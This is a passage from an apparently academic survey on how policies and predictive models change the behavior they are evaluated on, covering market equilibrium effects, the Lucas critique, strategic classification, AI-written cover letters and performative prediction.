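### What records from one market can show

A randomized trial in one market can estimate two of the four numbers. Treated and untreated people face the same price, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the direct effect. If the records include what people bought and sold, the difference between the two groups' excess demands estimates z₁ − z₀. The trial cannot estimate either price sensitivity, because everyone faced a single price. The usual margin of error for the direct effect is also wrong, because it ignores the small price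 changes that depend on which people were treated.

Measuring the sensitivities requires some variation in prices, which Munro and colleagues propose creating with small random discounts and fees. These show how people behave near the current price, but the global effect may depend on behavior at prices far from any in the experiment. Munro and colleagues therefore consider the global effect impossible to estimate from a single connected market without further assumptions.

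The analyst does not need the price sensitivities to evaluate a new policy that leaves prices unchanged, because prices then add nothing to the response gap. Suppose the agency has given the seed to 100 valley farmers, each of whom gains $80 and sells six extra crates. On hill farms the seed adds only three crates, but it also reduces spending on pesticide, for a total gain of $60 per farmer. Moving the seed to 200 hill farmers would keep the number of extra crates at 600, so the price would stay the same, but the farmers' total gain would rise from $8,000 to $12,000. Munro and colleagues show how to find the best policy that leaves prices unchanged. In a case like this one, that policy treats the people with the largest gain for each unit they add to supply, a ratio that an ordinary randomized trial can estimate.

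In auctions and school admissions, a known rule sets the price or the admission cutoff. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, runs a reweighted and slightly altered version of this rule on data from one market to estimate the effects of treating bidders or applicants. The method covers strategy-proof rules, under which each participant does best by reporting her true preferences whatever the others do, so she has no reason to change her report just because a policy has changed other people's.

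### Tuition subsidies and graduates' wages

Wages are prices too, and an education policy can change them. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, examined the common practice of using enrollment differences between places with different tuition to forecast the effect of a national subsidy. Local tuition differences have little effect on graduates' wages nationwide, but a national subsidy could change those wages.

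In one model of the US economy in the mid-1980s, people weigh the cost of college against the higher pay that follows. A $500 tuition subsidy, funded by a tax, raised college attendance in the model by 5.3 percent if wages were held fixed, but by only 0.46 percent if wages could adjust. When wages could adjust, an increase in college graduates lowered their pay relative to that of high school graduates, so people who foresaw this had little extra reason to enroll.

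The early results of such a program would depend on what wages students expected. In the model, students who anticipate the change in wages hardly respond to the subsidy even at first. If they assume current wages will last, early enrollment comes much closer to the fixed-wage forecast. Records from the first few years could therefore seem to confirm a forecast that later proves badly wrong.

Heckman and colleagues also simulated a $5,000 subsidy to make the effects on different groups easier to see. The table shows changes in the value of after-tax lifetime earnings, in 1995 dollars.

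| Education without subsidy → with subsidy | Share of people | Change at the old tax rate | Change after new taxes and tuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school → high school | 52.8% | +$9,512 | −$24 |
| High school → college | 2.5% | −$4,231 | +$1,529 |
| College → high school | 0.3% | −$46,711 | −$53,019 |
| College → college | 44.4% | −$7,654 | +$420 |

About 97 percent of people made the same choice with or without the subsidy, but their earnings changed anyway. High school graduates earned more because their skills had become scarcer, and college graduates earned less because theirs had become more common. The new taxes and the subsidy then canceled most of these changes. The earnings of people whose status did not change therefore include part of the policy's effect, yet analysts often use them as a baseline for what would have happened without the policy.

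The tenfold difference between the two enrollment figures depends on how strongly wages in the model respond to the number of graduates. Heckman and colleagues tried several other assumptions, including one in which tuition costs rise with enrollment, and still found a large effect with fixed wages and a much smaller one after wages adjusted.

### Markets with a few large firms

The formula does not apply when a single firm can move the price. Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, simulated this case in Cournot markets, mainly with four, six or eight firms. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and total output determines the price. Here the price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost a firm about 20 to make. Some firms received a subsidy of 5 per unit.

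A textbook calculation shows why the number of subsidized firms matters. If four firms have equal costs and each chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce, each makes 16 units, sells them at 36 and earns a profit of 256. If only one firm gets the subsidy, it makes 20 units and its profit rises by 144, to 400, while its rivals cut back to 15 units each. If all four get the subsidy, each makes 17 units, the price falls to 32, and each firm's profit rises by only 33, to 289. Buyers then receive four-fifths of the subsidy through the lower price.

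The lone subsidized firm sold four more units, but its rivals sold three fewer between them. Economists call this shift in sales "substitution". They call the growth of the whole market the "scale effect", and it is the only effect that remains when every firm gets the subsidy. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* uses the same distinction to interpret estimates from a market.

Demiroglu's simulated firms learned by trial and error instead of calculating the best output. Each kept a running estimate of the profit from each of 21 output levels, usually chose the level with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried another at random. The subsidy began after 2,500 of 20,000 rounds, and the outcome was a firm's average profit over the last 500. The simulator ran each market four times from the same starting point with the same random draws, whereas a researcher could observe only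 one of these runs in a real market. One run had no subsidies, one had the assigned subsidies, one subsidized every firm, and one reversed the assignment of a single randomly chosen firm.

The table gives the resulting effects on profit per firm when a random half of the firms received the subsidy. The middle two columns compare that assignment with no subsidies.

| Firms | Direct effect | Change for treated firms | Change for untreated firms | Global effect |
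|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 124.6 | +101.5 | −50.0 | 45.6 |
| 6 | 103.4 | +75.4 | −44.0 | 28.6 |
| 8 | 88.4 | +59.8 | −39.7 | 19.2 |

The direct effect was 2.7 times the global effect with four firms and 4.6 times with eight.

Demiroglu then tested whether standard estimators could find these effects from the data a researcher would have, with one assignment of subsidies in each of 300 markets. The five main estimators were a simple difference in averages, a regression within markets, a comparison of changes over time, and two machine learning methods, double machine learning and causal forests. When a random half of the firms in every market received subsidies, all five gave nearly the same estimate. With four firms per market, the estimate was about 151.5, more than three times the global effect, because it added the untreated firms' loss of 50 to the treated firms' gain of 101.5.

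The estimate is also 22 percent above the direct effect. Demiroglu suggests, but did not test, that this is because each market has a fixed number of subsidized firms, so a treated firm has one fewer treated rival than an untreated firm does. The textbook calculation supports this explanation. With equal costs, this difference of one rival would put the estimate 25 percent above the direct effect for four firms and 12.5 percent above it for eight, compared with 22.4 and 12.7 percent in the simulations.

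No estimator could have recovered the global effect from these markets, or from more markets with the same share of treated firms, without outside assumptions. If two of four firms get the subsidy, every treated firm has one treated rival and every untreated firm has two. The global effect compares two situations that never occur in the data, a treated firm with three treated rivals and an untreated firm with none. The analyst also can't separate the effect of a firm's own subsidy from the effect of its rivals' subsidies, because the two always change together.

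In a second design, a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the firms in each market were subsidized. In a market of four firms, subsidized firms then had zero, one or two subsidized rivals, and unsubsidized firms had one, two or three. An estimator that accounts for rivals can measure how profits change with each additional subsidized rival and extrapolate to the two missing cases, a subsidized firm with three subsidized rivals and an unsubsidized firm with none. When subsidies were random, the two machine learning methods that did this came within 9 percent of the true global effect, and the choice between them made little difference.

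The estimates were less accurate when a firm's costs and past profits influenced whether it got the subsidy. In that case, they were about 25 percent too low in markets of eight firms. With twelve firms, they were roughly a quarter to a third too low even when the subsidy was assigned at random, though about half of those markets had not stabilized by the end of the simulation.

These percentages describe one artificial market, which Demiroglu did not check against real industry data. Demand followed a straight line, and the firms could not remember or punish a rival's past moves. The firms also earned 1.2 to 1.8 times the textbook profit, which Demiroglu does not explain. The problem with a fixed treated share does not depend on these details, because it comes from which combinations of treatments the data contain.

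### Advertisers who bid again

Bottou and colleagues reweighted logs from Bing, but those logs could not show how advertisers would change their bids under new settings. Bing ranked ads by multiplying each bid by the estimated probability of a click, and charged each advertiser the lowest bid that would have produced the same placement.

Bottou and colleagues propose a correction for small changes to the system. The first step is to infer how much a click is worth to each advertiser. An advertiser who has settled on a bid presumably has nothing to gain from changing it slightly. If a slightly higher bid would bring her 20 more clicks a day and cost $30 more, a click must be worth about $1.50 to her. If it were worth more, she would already have raised her bid.

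Bing could obtain these figures by randomly varying its own estimates of click probability. Ads are ranked by bid times estimated click probability, so a 10 percent higher estimate puts an ad in the same position as a 10 percent higher bid would. Bing could not randomly raise the bids themselves, because advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they entered.

The next step is to work out how every advertiser would adjust her bid to the change, given that the others are adjusting theirs. This requires solving a system of linear equations with one equation per advertiser. The effect of the change on revenue, or on any other result, is then

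change in result = effect at the current bids + Σ (change in each bid × effect of that bid on the result)

The formula has the same structure as the tomato market formula, but with many bids instead of a single price. Its first term comes from the log, and the sum adds the effects of the new bids.

Bottou and colleagues had not put the whole method into practice when they wrote, and they used a simpler safeguard to tune real auctions. They used 12 million result pages to look for settings that would maximize the ads' estimated value to advertisers instead of Bing's revenue, while limiting the number of ads above the search results. A setting that merely raises prices can look profitable in a log and then lose money as advertisers cut their bids. Judging settings by their value to advertisers makes that mistake less likely, though it does not predict how advertisers will respond.

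The full correction also has gaps. It cannot estimate the value of a click to advertisers whose bids are too low for their ads to appear, so it leaves out any who would start winning under the new system. It gives only a lower limit on that value for advertisers who bid extremely high to win every auction. And if the change leaves an advertiser with no bid that earns a satisfactory return, the equations can no longer determine how that advertiser will respond.

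## How people and rivals change their behavior

People decide what to do partly by what they expect a policy to do, so a new policy can change habits that looked fixed in the records. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after the macroeconomist Robert Lucas. Advertisers who revise their bids after a change to an auction are one example.

### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to advise governments on policy. In simplified form, such a model is

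next year's economy = F(this year's economy, government policy, b, chance)

where b is a set of numbers describing how people respond, such as the share of extra income that they spend. Economists estimated b from past data, put a proposed policy into the equation and calculated what would follow.

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that b depends on the policy. How much people spend, invest or produce depends partly on what they expect the government to do. If they learn that the policy has changed, they revise their expectations and their decisions. The old data therefore yield b(π0), while the forecast requires b(π). Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". A model's success at forecasting under the old policy is no evidence that it will forecast well under a new one.

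One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating each change as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit to make firms buy sooner during a slump, and firms have more reason to hurry if the credit will soon end.

Lucas used an interest rate of 14 percent and assumed that equipment loses 15 percent of its value each year. With no credit, owning a $100 machine for a year costs $29, which is the price plus interest ($114) minus what the machine is still worth ($85). A permanent 10 percent credit lowers the price, the interest and the resale value by a tenth, so the year's cost falls to $26.10. The resale value falls because buyers of used machines could get the credit on new ones. If the credit is certain to end after this year, the firm pays $90 plus interest and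 still has a machine worth $85, so the cost is only $17.60. A firm that expects a credit next year faces a higher cost today, because the credit will lower the resale price of anything it buys now.

| What firms expect | Cost in a year without the credit | Cost in a year with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit at first, then a permanent one | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Credit lasts one year, then is absent for five on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
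| Credit every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the fall in this cost. The occasional credit therefore raises investment about 4.5 times as much as a forecast based on permanent credits would predict, and the alternating credit about seven times as much. These ratios are calculated from the model and assume that firms know the pattern and adjust within a year. Lucas expected them to be somewhat smaller if firms adjust more slowly.

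In his best-known example, a model of inflation, firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product. If inflation has averaged 2 percent, the records will show higher output in years when it happened to reach 4 percent. If a government then aims for 4 percent every year to raise output, firms will come to expect it, and output will return to normal while inflation stays at 4 percent.

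Lucas wrote that little in his essay was new. He credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and noted that founders of econometrics such as Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated most of his criticisms. Ragnar Frisch had made a similar argument in 1938.

Economists have disagreed about how much the problem matters in practice. Keynesian economists tested whether changes in policy and behavior could explain why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and doubted that Lucas's critique explained much of it. Lucas accepted that existing models forecast well over short periods, partly because most people adapt slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their equations. A test may find little effect if the recorded policies were similar or if people did not notice when one replaced another. Lucas thought that people's responses to a new policy would be predictable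 only if they understood it, which is more likely when a government announces a rule than when it makes a series of unexplained decisions.

### Applicants who respond to a scoring rule

A person who knows how a lender or an employer scores applications can change whatever the score rewards. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of an applicant's features, with a weight wⱼ on feature j. Each extra point is worth v dollars to her. Changing a feature costs her money or effort, and the cost grows with the square of the change, so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. She chooses new features x′ to maximize

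v Σⱼ wⱼx′ⱼ − (c/2) Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)²

where c sets how costly changes are. She keeps changing a feature until the next small change would cost as much as it earns:

v wⱼ = c(x′ⱼ − xⱼ)

x′ⱼ = xⱼ + (v/c)wⱼ

She changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If a point is worth $10 and c is 5, she raises a feature with a weight of 2 by four units and a feature with a weight of 1 by two units. She does not change a feature with a weight of zero.

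This matters for off-policy evaluation because the people in the log were already responding to the old policy. If its weights were w0, the logged features had moved by (v/c)w0. Under a new policy with weights w, they will move by (v/c)w instead, which shifts the whole distribution by (v/c)(w − w0). Features that the old policy ignored are the most misleading. Nobody had a reason to alter them, so they may predict outcomes very well in the log, and an analyst may therefore give them large weights.

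If everyone has the same v and c, every score rises by the same amount and the ranking of applicants does not change. But some people can change their features more easily than others, perhaps because they have better advice or fewer scruples, and the score then partly measures that advantage.

Many decisions depend on a cutoff, so the people who change their behavior are mostly those just below it. Suppose a lender has been lending to every applicant, regardless of the balance on their bank statement. Its records cover 1,000 borrowers with balances spread evenly between zero and $10,000. It earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $1,000 on each default.

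| Balance on the statement | Borrowers | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Under $3,000 | 300 | 70% |
| $3,000 to $5,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Over $5,000 | 500 | 95% |

The lender considers approving only applicants with at least $5,000. According to the records, 475 of the 500 people who qualify would repay and 25 would default, for a profit of $22,500 per 1,000 applicants.

But an applicant can borrow from a relative for the day the bank prints her statement. Suppose the loan is worth $400 to her, and raising her balance by d thousand dollars costs her 100 × d² dollars in fees and favors. She will do it if she is no more than $2,000 short of the cutoff. The 200 applicants with balances between $3,000 and $5,000 now all show $5,000, but they are no more likely to repay than before. The lender approves 700 people. Of these, 635 repay and 65 default, so the lender loses $1,500. The response gap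 is −$24,000. If the lender then raises the cutoff, applicants will adjust again. A separate theory covers this kind of repeated retraining.

### Gaming and improvement

The same 200 applicants could instead reach $5,000 by saving. If their savings help them through a bad month, they may become as likely to repay as the people who already had $5,000. In that case, 190 of them would repay instead of 160, and the lender would do better than it forecast.

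| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the records | 500 | 475 | 25 | $22,500 |
| Applicants change only their paperwork | 700 | 635 | 65 | −$1,500 |
| Applicants save, and saving makes them reliable | 700 | 665 | 35 | $31,500 |

Applicants game a rule when they change a feature without changing the outcome it predicts, and they improve when they change both. If some of the 200 applicants gamed the rule and others improved, about 73 percent would need to have improved for the lender to earn its forecast profit.

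The lender cannot tell from the records which will happen, because they would look the same whether savings made people repay or a steady job produced both the savings and the repayments. In the second case, even honest saving might not make an applicant more reliable, and the lender would lose money although nobody had deceived it. To predict its profit, the lender has to know what causes repayment as well as what accompanies it, and how much easier it is to fake a balance than to build one.

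### Employers who stop relying on cover letters

The lender in this example keeps reading bank statements as it always has, but people who receive altered information may learn to distrust it. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. A cover letter written for one specific job can work this way, because a less suitable applicant may not think it worth the effort. An AI program that writes such letters removes much of that effort.

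Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short online jobs, added a program of this kind in April 2023. With one click, workers could generate a letter based on the job description and their profile. Only workers with the more expensive memberships could use the program, and employers could not see who had used it.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, submitted from three months before the launch to five months after it. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a cover letter shared with the job description. They estimated the effect of access by comparing changes among 3,853 workers who could use the program with changes among 14,395 who could not.

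Access increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Many workers with access did not use the program, and using it increased tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most. Access also appeared to raise the chance of a callback, a private message from the employer, by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2 percent of the earlier rate. Cui and colleagues call this result suggestive, because even a small difference in how the two groups would have fared without the program could explain it.

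Employers responded less to tailoring after the launch. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored had a callback rate about 0.49 percentage points higher. Afterward the difference was 0.24 points, a fall of 51.8 percent. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch reduced their response by 51 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for newcomers, perhaps because the experienced employers could tell that the letters had changed.

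Workers who did not use the program were affected too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters written with the program and by 36 percent for the rest, though some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT. The site's program may not account for the whole decline, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the program's launch and there was no unaffected market for comparison. The timing is consistent with the program having an effect, since the link weakened within a month of its launch and stayed weak.

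As employers relied less on letters, they relied more on reputation. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, became 22 percent stronger. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project did not noticeably change, and neither did wages. Employers were apparently filling as many jobs as before but choosing differently among applicants, which probably made it harder for newcomers without reviews to get hired.

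### What employers lose with the signal

Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied the same site over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. They had a language model grade the applications on nine questions, giving the most weight to whether an application engaged with the particular job.

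Before ChatGPT's release, improving an application's grade by one standard deviation raised its chance of success as much as asking for $25.67 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement helped only as much as asking for $14.85 less. Employers' earlier preference for higher grades had been sensible, because workers who spent longer on an application got higher grades and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star review. They spent only about a minute and a half on average. But among applications written with the site's program, those that took longer had lower grades, and grades no longer predicted which of the hired workers would do well.

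Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if letters revealed nothing. They used data from before ChatGPT to build a model of the market in which workers choose a price and how much effort to put into a letter, and employers infer ability from what they see. Next they removed the letters from the model and let workers choose new prices.

| Outcome without letters | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiring rate of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
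| Hiring rate of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning price | −5% |
| Workers' total gains from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | less than +1% |

Able workers lose out partly because they tend to charge more. Without letters, employers give more weight to price, and able workers with high costs cannot easily lower their prices. Reputation does little to help them, because reputation, country and time of application together explain only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Employers barely lose on average, since lower prices nearly make up for hiring less able workers.

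The simulated fall in hiring of able workers is probably larger than the fall the site has seen so far. The simulation removes one signal completely, but employers in the 2024 data still gave letters some weight. It also includes no new way for employers to screen applicants, such as paying someone to do the first tenth of a job before offering the rest, which Galdin suggests in the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Cui and colleagues found stable wages, but this does not contradict the model, because they observed a partial loss of the signal over five months and did not measure the ability of the people hired.

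### The Tilburg experiments

Applicants for permanent jobs may have fewer reviews to rely on. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran an experiment in which 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly selected group could use ChatGPT and received a short guide to it, while the others could not use it. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each letter without knowing which group its writer was in.

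Letters from the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, and again the weakest letters improved most. The students' estimated chances of an interview did not rise significantly. ChatGPT had improved the introductions and closings, but recruiters' interest in interviewing a student depended mainly on the motivation section and clear writing. ChatGPT reduced language errors by more than a third but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain in interviews, and it used GPT-3.5. Current models write far better, so the weakness in the motivation sections may have disappeared.

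In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters grade some of the same letters. Some recruiters were told which letters had involved ChatGPT, and others were told only that some letters had. Recruiters who knew gave higher grades to the best letters written without ChatGPT and were more likely to invite those applicants. Recruiters who had to guess which letters had involved ChatGPT did no better than chance. Good writers therefore gain from proving that they wrote their own letters, but recruiters usually can't check.

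The Dutch and Freelancer.com results measure different things. In the Dutch experiment, recruiters rated each applicant on a five-point scale and did not have to divide a fixed number of interviews among them, so one student's better letter did not have to lower another's rating. By the spring of 2024, recruiters also knew that many applicants used ChatGPT, and they may already have been giving polished letters less weight. The Dutch experiment therefore estimates how ChatGPT affects one more user's ratings when recruiters may have begun to adjust, whereas on Freelancer.com researchers could observe the adjustment as it happened.

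### Why early users' gains do not last

None of these comparisons between users and non-users estimates what would happen if everyone had the tool. Cui and colleagues explain why using potential outcomes that depend on both a worker's own access and the state of the market. Their comparison measures the effect of access in the market after the launch, plus any difference in how the changed market affected the two groups. A change that hurts both groups equally does not appear in the comparison, however large it is.

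Competition for callbacks is one such change. Users of the tool gain partly at other applicants' expense, just as the promoted sellers on a shopping site gain partly at other sellers' expense. Once everyone has the tool, applicants gain on average only if better letters lead employers to contact more people.

Employers on Freelancer.com did not hire more people when they received more applications. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterward, while the share of jobs that led to a hire fell slightly. An application's chance of success fell by 55 percent. AI may not have caused all of the increase in applications, and Cui and colleagues saw no large jump when the site introduced its program.

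The other change is in how employers read a letter. In a simple example, half of all applicants are suited to a job. Without the tool, 80 percent of the suited and 20 percent of the unsuited send a tailored letter. An employer can then infer that the writer of a tailored letter has an 80 percent chance of being suited, and the writer of a generic letter a 20 percent chance. A random share of applicants then get the tool, and all of them use it to send tailored letters.

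| Share of applicants with the tool | Share of letters that are tailored | Chance that the writer of a tailored letter is suited |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The first person to swap a generic letter for a tailored one raises the employer's estimate of her from 20 percent to 80 percent. When half the applicants have the tool, the same swap raises it only to 60 percent. When everyone has it, the employer learns nothing from a letter and estimates 50 percent, the same as without reading it. The average estimate across all applicants is 50 percent in every row, so each user's gain comes with a loss for someone else. Records from the first users estimate V_log, the tool's value while employers still trust tailored letters, and they would show the same benefit whether or not that trust was about to disappear. Still, any one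 applicant would be worse off giving up the tool as long as employers read generic letters as a bad sign.

Able applicants can also respond by doing more. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that this can leave people worse off even if employers still identify ability perfectly. As an invented example, suppose that an applicant gains $100 if an employer considers her able, and that each page of a work portfolio costs an able applicant $5 of effort and a less able one $10. A ten-page portfolio is just long enough to deter imitation, because it would cost a less able applicant the full $100. It costs an able applicant $50. If AI lowers the costs to $3 and $4 a page, imitation is worthwhile up to 25 pages, so an able applicant has to spend $75 to stand out, which is half as much again as before.

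The outcome depends on what other evidence employers can collect. Vaccari's model also includes a signal that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. If employers can offer long enough trials, the trials alone deter imitation, and able applicants no longer need the longer portfolio. If trials are scarce, able applicants may decide that distinguishing themselves is not worth the effort, and they may end up submitting the same work as less able applicants.

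## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can change an outcome even if nobody tries to game it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. If a program predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. If a program predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps her at home, which makes the prediction self-negating. Accuracy records would mislead a hospital manager about both programs, since the first would look accurate partly because doctors acted on it and the second would look inaccurate because it had helped.

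### Can a published forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. In response, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, showed in 1954 that forecasters can allow for a forecast's influence and still be correct (reviewed in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

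Let ŷ be the forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome after the forecast is published, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 0.3 + 0.5ŷ. If a pollster forecasts 50 percent, the candidate gets 55 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent comes true. A correct forecast always exists if R is continuous. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the curve between them must meet the line where the outcome equals the forecast.

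The argument fails if R jumps. Suppose a traffic service publishes the chance that a bridge will be jammed. If the published chance is 50 percent or more, drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. If the chance is lower, they all use it and it jams. Whatever chance the service publishes will therefore be wrong.

### The distribution map

In a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought this problem into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, such as the weights in a credit score. Let z be a data point, usually a person's features and outcome, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about z.

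Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead assume that deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and they call D the distribution map. The map covers a model's total effect on the data without specifying a cause, so it can include crowding, price changes and applicants who adjust their features.

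The map leads to two ways of scoring a model:

performative risk: PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ)

decoupled risk: Risk(θ, D(φ)) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(φ)

Performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that results from deploying it. Decoupled risk is the same model's average loss on the data that results from deploying another model, φ, which an analyst can estimate from a log. If reward is the negative of loss, then V_log is the negative of the decoupled risk, V_dep is the negative of the performative risk, and the response gap is the decoupled risk minus the performative risk.

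If the records include everyone's outcome, the analyst does not need to reweight them. She can calculate what the new model would have predicted for each person and compare that with what happened.

### Two groups of students

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the prediction. For a more concrete version, imagine a college with equal numbers of full-time and part-time students. It tells each student her predicted chance of passing an exam, which is 0.5 + θ for full-time students and 0.5 − θ for part-time students. High predictions encourage students and low ones discourage them, so the true chances of passing are

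full-time: 0.5 + μ + εθ

part-time: 0.5 − μ − εθ

Here μ = 0.2 is the difference that would exist if the predictions had no influence, and ε = 0.25 is the strength of that influence. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

During the logging period the college told everyone that her chance was 50 percent (θ = 0), and 70 percent of full-time students and 30 percent of part-time students passed. Working out the averages gives

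decoupled risk on the log = 0.25 − 0.4θ + θ²

performative risk = 0.25 − 2(0.2 + 0.25θ)θ + θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ²

The decoupled risk is lowest at θ = 0.2, and the performative risk is lowest at θ = 0.4.

| θ | Prediction for full-time students | Their pass rate after deployment | Loss on the log | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.210 | 0.190 |
| 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.214 | 0.179 |
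| 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.250 | 0.170 |

An analyst relying on the log would prefer θ = 0.2 to θ = 0.4, but θ = 0.4 does better once the college uses it. Both models do better in deployment than on the log, with response gaps of 0.02 for θ = 0.2 and 0.08 for θ = 0.4.

The model with θ = 0.4 has a lower expected loss than the model with θ = 0.2 because it makes the results easier to predict, even though its predictions are off by 10 percentage points rather than 5. A prediction's expected loss is the outcome's variance plus the squared error in the predicted chance. This is 0.1875 + 0.0025 = 0.19 for θ = 0.2 and 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 for θ = 0.4. The variance falls because more full-time students pass and more part-time students fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing the loss "steering", as opposed to "learning". A college that cared about its students would not want it, since the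 part-time pass rate falls from 30 percent to 20 percent.

### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

When the college deploys a model with parameter θ, the parameter that best fits the resulting data is 0.2 + 0.25θ. A stable model satisfies θ = 0.2 + 0.25θ, which gives θ = 0.267. Its predictions are exactly right, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon wanted. The optimal model has θ = 0.4, which is higher than the 0.3 that best fits the data it produces. If the college deployed the optimal model and then repeatedly retrained on the results, it would get θ = 0.3, then 0.275, and so on toward the stable model. Performative risk would rise at every step, although each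 new model would fit the latest data better than the model it replaced.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data after deployment, fitting a new model to them and seeing whether it does any better. The developer cannot check optimality in a similar way, because those data generally do not show how other models would perform if they were deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

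### When retraining settles down

Developers usually retrain a model when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data do not respond too strongly to the model.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. This distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. If γ is large, even a small departure from the best model raises the loss a lot, so a small change in the data cannot move the best model far. The number β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, changes when a data point moves by one unit.

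If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. The proof compares what happens when a developer retrains after deploying two different models, θ and θ′. Let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the new models that result. Leaving aside any limits on which parameters are allowed, the argument has four steps:

1. The two sets of data are at most ε × |θ − θ′| apart.
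2. For any one model, the slope of the average loss therefore differs between the two sets by at most βε × |θ − θ′|.
3. At G(θ′), the slope is zero on the data from θ′, because G(θ′) is the best fit there. On the data from θ, the slope at G(θ′) is therefore at most βε × |θ − θ′|.
4. On the data from θ, the slope at a distance r from the best fit, G(θ), is at least γr. The distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) is therefore at most (εβ/γ) × |θ − θ′|.

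Retraining thus brings any two models closer together if εβ/γ is below 1. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so any other model moves closer to it. In the college example, β and γ are both 2, and each round cuts the distance to a quarter of what it was. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656.

The traffic service's forecasts for the bridge never settle. If the service forecasts a 0 percent chance of a jam, the bridge jams. After retraining on that day's data, the service forecasts 100 percent and the bridge stays clear, so the next forecast is 0 percent again. Every forecast has the maximum loss of 1. A constant forecast of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.25, the lowest possible, but retraining never produces it because it never fits the latest data best. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this cycle as an example with no stable model.

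Retraining can also fail when the data respond smoothly. If the outcome is 1 + 2θ and the model predicts θ, retraining from zero gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, although a stable model exists at θ = −1. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never converge if any one of their conditions fails.

### How good is a stable model?

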